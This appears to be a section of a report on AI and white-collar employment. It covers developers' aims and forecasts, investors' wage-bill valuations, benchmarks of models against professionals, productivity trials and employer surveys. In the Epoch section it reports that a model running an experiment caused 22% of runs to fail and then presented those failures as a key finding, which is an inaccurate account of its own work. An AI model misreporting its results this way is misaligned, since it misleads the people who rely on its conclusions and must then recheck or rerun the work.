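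Developers also have a practical reason to build tools rather than replacements for workers. In Gans and Goldfarb's O-ring model, AI that does part of a job can make the person doing the rest more valuable, so a seller can profit without anyone losing work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around it. But they also described reduced hiring, though few layoffs, so tools can displace people too.

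*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that as the company's AI agents spread, it produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. By August 2026, its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Employees were still necessary, and their attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Over the same period, junior jobs made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring. This is what one would expect if AI helped experienced staff and replaced some of the work of beginners, although a growing company can hire a smaller share of juniors without hiring fewer of them.

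### What customers do with Claude

Customers decide how to use an AI product, whatever its developer intends. Anthropic is unusual in publishing figures on how customers use its products, and the figures differ sharply between its chat service and its business customers.

Complementary use made up 53% of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat service, in February 2026, and automation made up 44%, according to Business Data Solutions' summary of Anthropic's data. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* also gives the 53% figure. Each share had moved by only one percentage point since November. The share of conversations in which the user hands over a task had changed more before then, rising from 27% in January 2025 to 39% that August and falling to 32% in November (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic suggested that new features, such as memory of earlier conversations,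 had encouraged people to work more closely with Claude, but it still thought the underlying trend was towards automation. These shares also include use outside work, since only 45% of the February conversations were for work.

Businesses mostly use Claude through its API, which lets their own software send requests to the model. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77% of this use as automation, compared with about half on Claude.ai. The 77% figure is the most recent overall one Anthropic has stated for businesses, and it is probably too high now. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes a sharp fall in the automation share of API traffic by February 2026, though its main text doesn't give the new share.

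The fall doesn't necessarily mean businesses had become more cautious about automation. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made up a growing share of API traffic, and it splits one job into many small requests, which Anthropic's classifier labels separately. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Meanwhile, two kinds of highly automated work at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months: finding and emailing potential customers, which is what Artisan sells, and monitoring markets to propose trades.

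The chat figures probably understate delegation too, because work is moving from chat to agents. Anthropic's June 2026 report found that a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session that produced a blog post took one human instruction. Claude Code sessions also scored an average of 0.37 points higher than chats on a five-point scale of how much the AI decided for itself. About two-thirds of that difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of work, and the rest from differences in what they asked for.

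### The forecasts and the retreat

Executives' predictions have received more attention than any of these documents. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise US unemployment to 10–20%. In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, predicted that AI would fully automate the tasks of white-collar workers such as accountants and lawyers within 12 to 18 months (quoted in Mousicos, 2026, *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative*).

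By early summer, Suleyman and Altman had softened their claims. Altman told an event at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia in May that fewer entry-level white-collar jobs had disappeared than expected, and admitted his intuitions were "just off". In June, Suleyman said on a podcast that AI would help white-collar workers complete their tasks rather than replace their roles altogether. Mousicos reports that in May Amodei had also backed away from his earlier claims.

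Suleyman presented the June remark as a clarification, and the difference between tasks and jobs gives that some support. But if AI fully automated all of an accountant's tasks, the accountant would have no work left for AI to help with. The June remark makes sense only if AI automates just some of the tasks, or if people keep doing work that no task list includes. Either is a much weaker prediction than the February one.

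*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in July that Peter McCrory, the head of economics, saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. The headline overstates the conflict. McCrory was describing the present and Amodei's prediction runs to 2030, so both could be right. The projections by Anthropic's economists in *Scenarios for our Economic Future* depend on how fast AI makes the economy grow. Unemployment in 2030 stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth, and knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer only if growth is faster than any in economic history. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) covered these scenarios, but its headline describes the most disruptive end of the range.

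The retreat was also incomplete. In November 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026) again reported Amodei's view that AI could disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. Later that month, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) reported a milder version, in which AI could replace some of these jobs within five years. If the five years restart each time someone repeats the forecast, it can never be proved wrong. Press accounts have also exaggerated the forecast. Ishtiaque's headline omits "entry-level", and Mousicos writes that Amodei predicted the loss of all white-collar jobs.

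### Warning, sales pitch or caution

Developers have a commercial interest in these forecasts, since a prediction that AI will replace lawyers is also a claim about how good the product is. Sceptics often dismiss the forecasts as marketing for this reason, but the record only partly supports them. Investors were the audience most likely to welcome a promise of replacement, yet Anthropic's filing for them described making workers more productive. Lawyers may have toned it down, because companies can be sued for misleading statements in such filings. But if Anthropic had only wanted to sell its product, it would also have done better to keep quiet about McCrory's findings and its own reduced share of junior hires.

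Political caution explains some of the retreat. OpenAI published more conciliatory principles a month before Altman's admission. Suleyman softened the February forecast after four months, long before its deadline could have shown it to be wrong. But Altman's stated reason, that fewer jobs had disappeared than expected, can be checked, and McCrory's reading of the data two months later supports it.

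Amodei's forecast looks most like a sincere warning, mainly because he kept making it after others had stopped and around the time of Anthropic's stock-market debut, when it could have attracted unwelcome attention from politicians. A sincere forecast can still be wrong, and Anthropic would profit from the outcome he warns about. The forecast also isn't evidence of a goal, since an executive can expect job losses without wanting them. Similarly, a goal doesn't depend on a forecast, and Mechanize wants full automation whether or not it is close.

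### Where the accusation holds

Judged by stated goals, the accusation that AI developers aim to replace workers is true of Mechanize. It is partly true of OpenAI, which aims in its charter for systems that could replace most workers but doesn't make replacement the purpose. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft do not list replacement as a goal in the documents and statements above.

Training methods support the accusation that AI developers aim to replace workers against the widest range of companies, because any developer that rewards a model for finishing office work without human help is building a possible substitute for the person who does that work, whatever the product is called. Pricing and advertising support the accusation mainly against companies that sell AI agents for particular jobs. So far, these companies have mostly targeted customer-service staff, junior salespeople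 and programmers. There is less evidence that developers intend to replace lawyers and accountants, and it consists largely of the training methods and forecasts like Suleyman's.

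## How investors put a price on replacing expert labour

Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, used to estimate the size of the market for office software from what customers spent on software. Many now estimate the market for AI from what customers spend on wages. This makes the market look many times larger, but it assumes that AI will do work that employers now pay people to do.

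### From the software budget to the wage bill

Investors start with the total amount employers pay for one kind of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the United States had about 1.58 million jobs for accountants and auditors in 2024, with median pay of $81,680. Multiplying the two gives a wage bill of about $130 billion a year. Employers' actual spending is somewhat higher, because high earners pull the average above the median and employers also pay for benefits.

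An AI company could collect the whole $130 billion only if its software did all the work and customers paid as much for it as they used to pay their staff. A more realistic estimate needs two more numbers:

seller's revenue = wage bill × share of the work automated × share of the saving that the seller keeps.

For American accountants, in billions of dollars a year, this comes to:

| Share of work automated | Seller keeps 10% of the saving | Seller keeps 50% | Seller keeps 100% |
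|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 6.5 | 13 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 19.5 | 39 |
| 100% | 13 | 65 | 130 |

The largest figure is a hundred times the smallest, and official statistics don't determine either of the two shares. Current prices are close to the bottom of the range. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's business customers pay an average of less than $75 a month for each person who uses Claude for something other than programming. That is at most $900 a year, or 1.1% of the median accountant's pay. If every accountant in the country subscribed at that price, Anthropic would earn about $1.4 billion a year.

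### Selling the work instead of the tool

*Services*, published by Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known venture firms, argues for counting wages when estimating the size of the market for AI. In its accounting example, a company might spend $10,000 a year on bookkeeping software and $120,000 on an accountant to close the books. The paper calls AI sold as a tool a "copilot" and AI sold as finished work an "autopilot". Harvey, for instance, sells its AI to law firms, while Crosby sells finished confidentiality agreements directly to the companies that need them. Sequoia defines the market for autopilots as "all labour spend in a category".

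Whether the autopilot is the better business depends on the share of the work it takes over and the share of the saving it keeps. If it took over 30% of the $120,000 accountant's work and kept half the saving, it would earn $18,000, nearly twice the software budget. If competition left it with only a tenth of the saving, it would earn $3,600, less than it would from selling the $10,000 tool.

Sequoia Capital advises start-ups to begin with work that companies already outsource, because changing suppliers is easier than reorganising staff. It values outsourced accounting and auditing in the US at $50–80 billion a year and routine legal transactions at $20–25 billion. If start-ups follow this advice, employees of outside suppliers will lose work first, and the client's own headcount won't change. Sequoia values management consulting at $300–400 billion, but it considers the work mostly judgement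 and names no promising start-up in that market. However, it expects AI to take over more judgement as it collects data on how professionals exercise it.

Other venture firms made similar arguments earlier. Foundation Capital's *The AI Hype* describes a shift to "Service-as-Software", in which "AI automates the whole job", and puts the opportunity at $4.6 trillion. Half of that is worldwide salaries in sales and marketing, software engineering, security and human resources, and the rest includes outsourced services. A year later, in *The $4.6T Services-as-Software opportunity*, the firm's partners Garg and Gupta (2025) counted thousands of new AI companies, "each pitching an intelligent agent to replace human workers", including accountants and paralegals.

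At Andreessen Horowitz, Rampell (2024) wrote in *Input Coffee, Output Code* that "software becomes labor" and compared the $300 billion a year that companies spend on business software with white-collar pay worth "many, many trillions". *How AI is Transforming Labor Markets* (Rampell, Strange and Haber, 2024) extended the comparison to American nurses, who earn more than $600 billion a year in total but have almost no software of their own. This method counts what people earn without checking which of their tasks AI can do. Much of nursing is physical, for example, so software can't compete for most of that pay.

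The same firm also argues that AI won't cause mass unemployment. George (2026), in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy*, says that people who expect it wrongly assume there is a fixed amount of work to do. By George's account, spreadsheets eliminated about a million bookkeeping jobs in the US but created about 1.5 million jobs for financial analysts. This is compatible with Rampell's pitch, since AI companies could capture much of what employers now spend on wages while employers spend as much or more on new work. Rampell also denied that white-collar work would end. But George's argument is about the whole economy, and workers in the particular professions Rampell's pitch covers could still lose out. Bookkeepers who couldn't become analysts did, and George accepts that AI will eliminate some roles.

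### Buying firms to automate them

Some investors buy the service firms whose work they want to automate. General Catalyst's *The Future of Services* (2025) calls this the "AI-enabled roll-up". The venture firm backs a start-up that builds AI for one industry, then helps it buy established businesses in that industry. Eudia, which makes legal AI, bought Johnson Hana, a legal-services company with more than 300 people, in July 2025. Crescendo, which automates customer service, bought the call-centre company PartnerHero. The owner of a service firm keeps all the savings from automation without having to bargain with a customer over them, although the acquisition price may already include some of them.

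General Catalyst's companies aim to double profit margins, often to 30–40%, which they could do with or without dismissing staff. Take a firm with $100 million in revenue and $85 million in costs, a margin of 15%. To reach 30% without growing, it has to cut costs by $15 million, and most of a service firm's costs are pay. It could also keep its costs the same and raise revenue by about 21%, which takes two years at 10% a year, with existing staff doing the extra work. General Catalyst emphasises growth, and describes accountants who stop processing tax forms and start advising small businesses that couldn't afford advice before. It doesn't report how staff numbers have changed at the firms it bought.

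One of its examples shows that a surge in demand may not protect jobs. When a regional telecoms company installed Crescendo's system, the number of resolved calls tripled in the first week, because customers had given up on reporting problems. General Catalyst says the system can fully automate more than 80% of customer interactions. If it handled 80% of the tripled volume, people would handle 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 times as many calls as before, a fall of 40%.

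Several other venture firms have adopted the strategy. Contrary Research reports that Thrive Capital created a $1 billion vehicle for it in 2024, which has backed the accounting group Crete. Mascarenhas's *Venture Capital's Latest Strategy* also names 8VC. According to Fortune (2024), General Catalyst set aside $1.5 billion in 2024 to create companies, mostly around AI. These sums are small compared with the $6 trillion in annual revenue that General Catalyst attributes to the American service industries it hopes to transform.

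### Anthropic's $30 trillion market

Anthropic has made the largest wage-bill calculation so far. Before its stock-market listing, the company planned to tell investors that its total addressable market, the revenue it would have if it captured every possible sale, was more than $30 trillion a year. Relaying a Wall Street Journal report in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*, Nolan (2026) explains that the company based the figure on all the work AI models could do. Its October registration statement valued knowledge work at more than $40 trillion.

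Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*) and another $16.8 billion in the third quarter (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Four quarters at the third-quarter rate would be about $67 billion, or 0.2% of $30 trillion. Even the nearly $200 billion a year it reportedly aims to reach by the end of the decade would be under 1%. Alex Brunicki of the venture firm Backed VC told Nolan that professional investors would treat the $30 trillion as a mission statement and forecast revenue from contracts and planned products, but that small investors might take it literally.

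Anthropic's valuation depends partly on which market investors have in mind. When the company was worth $380 billion, 27 times its annual revenue, ION Analytics thought the main open question was whether it would stay within the software market or take over "whole services industries". By August 2026, with revenue running at $65 billion a year, Nolan reported an expected valuation of $2 trillion, about 31 times revenue. Most of the increase therefore came from higher revenue, and only a little from investors paying more per dollar of revenue.

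Listing documents also have to describe risks to shareholders, which differ from the risks to workers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly because a company warns shareholders about job losses only insofar as they could hurt the company, for example by provoking new laws. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people materially affected by its conduct (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). Those people could include displaced accountants, but the duty doesn't set how much weight their interests get.

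### What share prices reveal

Share prices reflect the beliefs of far more investors than a venture firm's essay does, and these investors lose money if they are wrong. The best-known reaction to AI-related job cuts came in February 2026, when the payments company Block announced it was cutting its workforce, by 40% according to Fortune, because of AI. Its shares rose more than 20% in after-hours trading.

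That doesn't show that AI could do the work of the people who left. Suppose a company dismisses 4,000 people who cost it $200,000 each a year. It saves $800 million a year, and if investors value the company at ten times its annual profit, the cuts add $8 billion to its value (ignoring tax and severance pay). The $8 billion is the same whether AI takes over the work, the remaining staff do it or nobody needed it. Investors only have to believe that revenue will hold up. Block published its quarterly results at the same time, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the layoffs.

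Investors do not always welcome layoffs. Goldman Sachs analysts reported in late 2025 that companies' shares fell by about 2% on average after recent layoff announcements. Studies like this usually subtract the overall market's movement from the change in each company's share price, then average the results over many announcements. Averaging removes much of the noise from other news, but the result still reflects a change in expected profit.

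In early February 2026, investors sold shares in companies that supply software and information to professionals, after Anthropic released add-ons that let its Claude Cowork agent do routine legal work such as reviewing contracts. Shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which both own large legal databases, fell by around 15% in a day, and shares in Indian outsourcing companies such as Infosys also fell. Fortune (2026) put the wider software sell-off at about $1 trillion. Rampell had expected AI to be a giant opportunity for established software companies, which could charge for "quasi humans" on top of their existing products, but by 2026 many shareholders evidently thought newcomers would take that business.

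The sell-off is ambiguous evidence of whether investors expect AI to replace lawyers. Thomson Reuters would lose sales if law firms employed fewer lawyers, but also if they kept all their lawyers and switched to a cheaper research tool. Outsourcing companies' share prices are more direct evidence about labour, since these companies mostly sell their employees' time. But those prices could also fall because investors expect clients to use AI to bring the work back in-house.

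Later in the year, shares in the companies building AI fell too. The seven largest US technology companies lost about $800 billion in value on July 23, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had just reported sharply higher revenue but was spending more cash than it brought in. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and possible political obstacles to data centres. Investors could have had all these worries without changing their minds about whether AI can do an accountant's work.

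Investors were nervous because so much money was at stake. The five largest US technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expected about twice that in 2026. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match this spending. They calculate that the spending makes sense if a successful AI boom makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The spending is good evidence that executives believe in such a boom, though executives have been wrong about expensive technologies before.

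### Who keeps the saving

Sceptics mostly attack the second share in the formula. In *Is Anthropic Making Money?*, the economist Brad DeLong expects nobody to make a fortune selling language models, because rivals can always offer one that is nearly as good. He admits that he made the same argument about Google and Facebook and was very wrong. Brunicki, who is more optimistic about AI companies, also thinks cheap open-source models could limit Anthropic's share of the labour market. Customers are already getting some of the gains. Rijo reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut their cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5.

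If DeLong is right, AI shares are overpriced, but skilled workers are no safer. In the accountants' table, AI that automates 30% of the work earns its seller $39 billion if the seller keeps the whole saving and $3.9 billion if it keeps a tenth. Employers buy the same amount of automation in both cases, but they have a stronger reason to buy it in the second because it is cheaper. AI shares could therefore fall while displacement speeds up, unless cheaper accounting raised demand enough to offset the displacement.

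A second objection is that AI has not yet made the economy much more productive. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama, calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), he used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the stock-market boom. The first figure is small because the US imports most of the equipment. Both figures measure extra spending and leave out any work that AI does. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT launched, so much of this extra spending could vanish if investors lost confidence in those companies.

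Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, also find that AI has had small effects on productivity so far, and think the recent improvement probably has older causes. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the opposite view, that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from earlier investments in AI. According to Yicai, even Furman's best guess is that annual productivity growth will rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, which would be a large change if it lasted.

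Furman also thinks AI is capable of more than the small gains suggest. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Furman estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council's staff of 35 used to do. Furman told Yicai that most companies have not yet used AI on a large scale, and that perhaps 10% have worked out how to get substantial gains from it.

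## Tests of AI against professionals

Furman's estimate that ten people with AI could do most of the work of 35 is an informed guess about one office. For firmer evidence, several groups have given AI models work that experts are paid to do and had professionals grade the results. The best scores range from about 16% to over 80%, largely because the tests differ in how much of the job the AI has to do and in what counts as a pass.

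### Blind comparison with an expert

OpenAI's test, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers an unusually wide range of professions, with 44 occupations that include lawyers, accountants, software developers and nurses. These are the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each of the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or slide deck that the professional produced in response.

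The model gets the same request and files. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the occupation compared its work with the human's without being told which was which, spending over an hour on each comparison. The blinding was imperfect, partly because the model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. In the first results, from autumn 2025, graders rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, at least as good as the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Stronger models have come out since, so the 2025 conclusion that models were only approaching experts is out of date.

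Graders' preferences are a loose standard, since two experts who judged the same pair agreed only 71% of the time. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing work, they most often judged it usable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. Roughly 3% of it was catastrophic, meaning it contained errors as serious as a wrong diagnosis.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) think it is a mistake to choose occupations for a test by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for tracking the best models, but GDPval's breadth is more useful for judging how many professions AI could affect.

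### Whole commissions and simulated offices

Models do much worse when they have to deliver a complete project that a client would pay for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests this. According to the Chinese news site ifeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the test consists of 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, worth over $144,000 in total. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

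The best AI agent passed 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, the highest score in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Part of the rise may come from a better set-up. The newer models had a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised each draft until it accepted one or the budget ran out.

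Some of the failures were hard to spot. One project called for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge that would have passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. Much of the index is visual work, such as animation and product design, so a low score is better evidence about designers than about lawyers or accountants.

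Mercor, a company that hires out experts to AI developers, has built tests closer to law and finance. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 cases from each of four jobs: investment banking associate, management consultant, associate at a large law firm and primary care doctor. GPT-5 came top with 67.0%. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) set 480 longer tasks that require models to use files and software, and the best score was 24.0%. A month later, in February 2026, Google reported 33.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is also now an old model.

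The drop is partly due to how the tests are marked. The 67.0% score includes credit for each criterion an answer meets, but a model passes an APEX-Agents task only if it meets the full standard in a single attempt. Suppose a task has five criteria and a model has an 80% chance of meeting each one independently. It would average 80% with partial credit, but meet all five only 33% of the time (0.8^5). The APEX-Agents tasks are also harder to complete. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), an AI developer's paper that uses both tests, describes GDPval as measuring the quality of a finished product and APEX-Agents as measuring sustained work across many files and applications.

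### One organisation's own work

Epoch AI tests models on jobs its staff regularly do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades them as it would an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be content to automate the task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six recent models met this standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a bad sign for employers who hope to use AI to check work done by AI.

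*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from the October round. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A colleague who read only the conclusion would have been misled, and one who checked the set-up would have had to rerun the experiment. A model that scores 82% can therefore save much less than 82% of the work.

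Epoch's test covers a handful of tasks at one unusual organisation, but it shows how AI can begin to replace human work. Epoch removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. In November, two Claude models also reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre. A firm could stop buying such analysis from contractors even if AI still fell short of the standard for employees.

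### Twenty-seven hours, half the time

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

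A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that an employer can hand over three days of work and forget about it. METR assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In a simple version of its curve, a model with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability

p = 1 / (1 + t/h).

On this curve, a 27-hour task has a 50% chance of success. For an 80% chance, the task can take at most 27/4 hours, or just under seven, and for 98%, at most 27/49 hours, or about 33 minutes. The real curve may be steeper or flatter, but the 98% figure matters because METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only at that level of reliability.

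The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours.

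METR's and Epoch's results are compatible because they concern different work and use different pass marks. Training relies heavily on automatic scores, which are easy to produce for a program but not for a research plan. METR's update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models from a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Opus 5.5 were borderline.

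The gap is even wider in real workplaces. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares benchmark-based projections of the length of task AI can complete with data on how OpenAI's employees use its models. At 80% success, the projected length was 33 times the length OpenAI observed for the same models. This figure is rough because the projections are not direct measurements by METR, and employees may assign some tasks that nobody could complete. Outside software, longer tasks may not be harder for AI. In the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer, and AI could finish some work in minutes that takes people hours but failed at transcribing music.

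### Professionals with and without AI

In most of these tests, the model works alone. Randomised trials instead measure the effect of professionals working with AI, by randomly assigning which professionals, or which of their tasks, get it.

In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran the best-known trial in software, in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. The developers could use AI on about half the tasks, chosen at random, and those tasks took 19% longer. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. By February 2026, METR had newer data in which developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because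 many developers now declined to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI. The 19% slowdown doesn't apply to current models, but the developers misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves.

For *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 upper-year law students six realistic assignments. Students worked with OpenAI's o1-preview, with the legal research tool Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools improved quality on most of the assignments. o1-preview raised productivity, a measure combining quality and speed, by 34% to 140% on the assignments where the gain was clear. It also led to more invented material, while students using Vincent AI, which retrieves real legal sources, produced about as much as those working without AI. The participants were not yet lawyers, and both tools are now outdated.

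An older trial has the clearest evidence on who gains from AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group with GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who had it worked 25% faster, and graders scored their work over 40% higher. Those who had performed below average beforehand improved by 43%, and the others by 17%. On a business problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. Current models are so much better that these percentages no longer apply.

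### From a finished task to a smaller team

Matching professionals on a task does not by itself make AI a replacement for them, because someone still has to find the work and explain it. GDPval gives the model tasks that have already been chosen and explained, and reviewers considered 89% of its requests well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. Epoch's tasks are a better test of whether models can handle missing details, because models have to gather some of the context themselves. GDPval also excludes work that needs extensive tacit knowledge or conversations with other people, though professionals often find out what a client wants through such conversations.

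Then someone has to check the result. The GDPval tasks took experts an average of 404 minutes, and GPT-5 was 90 times as fast. But reading its work took an expert 109 minutes, and if the work was not good enough the expert had to do the task anyway. With w as the share of AI work that is good enough, the average time per task is

model's time + checking time + (1 − w) × 404 minutes.

GPT-5's share was 39%, so it made experts only 1.12 times as fast. Here is the same calculation with higher shares and quicker checking, keeping GPT-5's working time of about 4.5 minutes:

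| Share of AI work that is good enough | Speed with 109 minutes of checking | Speed with 55 minutes of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 83% | 2.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 100% | 3.6 times | 6.8 times |

Even a model that never failed would make experts less than four times as fast if they kept checking its work as carefully as before. An employer's savings therefore depend heavily on how soon it trusts the model enough to check less.

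Liability limits how far employers can trust AI with professional work, and none of these tests measures it. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for every citation in it, even if AI drafted it. GPT-5 fell short on about 61% of GDPval tasks. If 3% of those failures were catastrophic, they would make up about 1.83% of all tasks. If each catastrophic error cost $20,000 and nobody caught it, the average cost would be about $366 per task, slightly more than the $361 an expert cost to do the work. Newer models may make far fewer such errors, but an employer would want to know the rate for its own work before it stopped checking the output.

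The tests also only partly measure how hard it is to integrate AI into a workplace. APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index require models to use ordinary software, but an accounting firm has its own systems, access rules and confidential client files, and connecting AI to them can take months.

AI is not always cheap. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, and 15.8% of its attempts were acceptable. If every attempt used the full amount, each acceptable project would cost about $950, compared with an average freelance fee of about $600. A client could reduce that cost by giving AI only the kinds of project it usually completes acceptably.

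Solving all these problems still wouldn't determine how many people the employer needs. If AI takes over monthly reporting, which fills a tenth of the week for each of ten analysts, the firm saves the hours of one full-time post. But it can cut the post only if the other nine analysts can absorb the rest of that person's work. Otherwise, each analyst gains half a day a week, which the firm may use to serve more clients. On the O-ring account, the extra time could also make the analysts' remaining work more valuable. A freelancer who sells only monthly reports has no other work to fill the time.

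## What employers report and plan

Managers decide what to do with the hours that AI saves, but surveys of them give very different results. In central bank surveys, most executives say that AI hasn't changed employment at their firms, and on average they expect it to cause a small fall. In some consultancies' polls, nearly all executives expect layoffs. Most of the businesses that Anthropic interviewed for a study published in November 2026 said they were already hiring less. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the respondents run different kinds of company and are estimating different things.

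### Little change so far, a little more to come

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They worked with central banks, partly because that makes executives more likely to respond. Each executive reported how AI had affected their firm over the past three years and how they expected it to affect the firm over the next three.

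Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment, and 89% reported none on sales per employee. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. These figures are roughly consistent, because productivity growth is approximately output growth plus the fall in employment (0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5). On average, executives therefore expected to use about half of the productivity gain to produce more and half to employ fewer people. A 0.7% fall would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028.

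American workers who answered the same questions were more optimistic than executives, expecting AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years. Executives presumably know more about their firms' staffing plans, but they may not know much about AI, which they used for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

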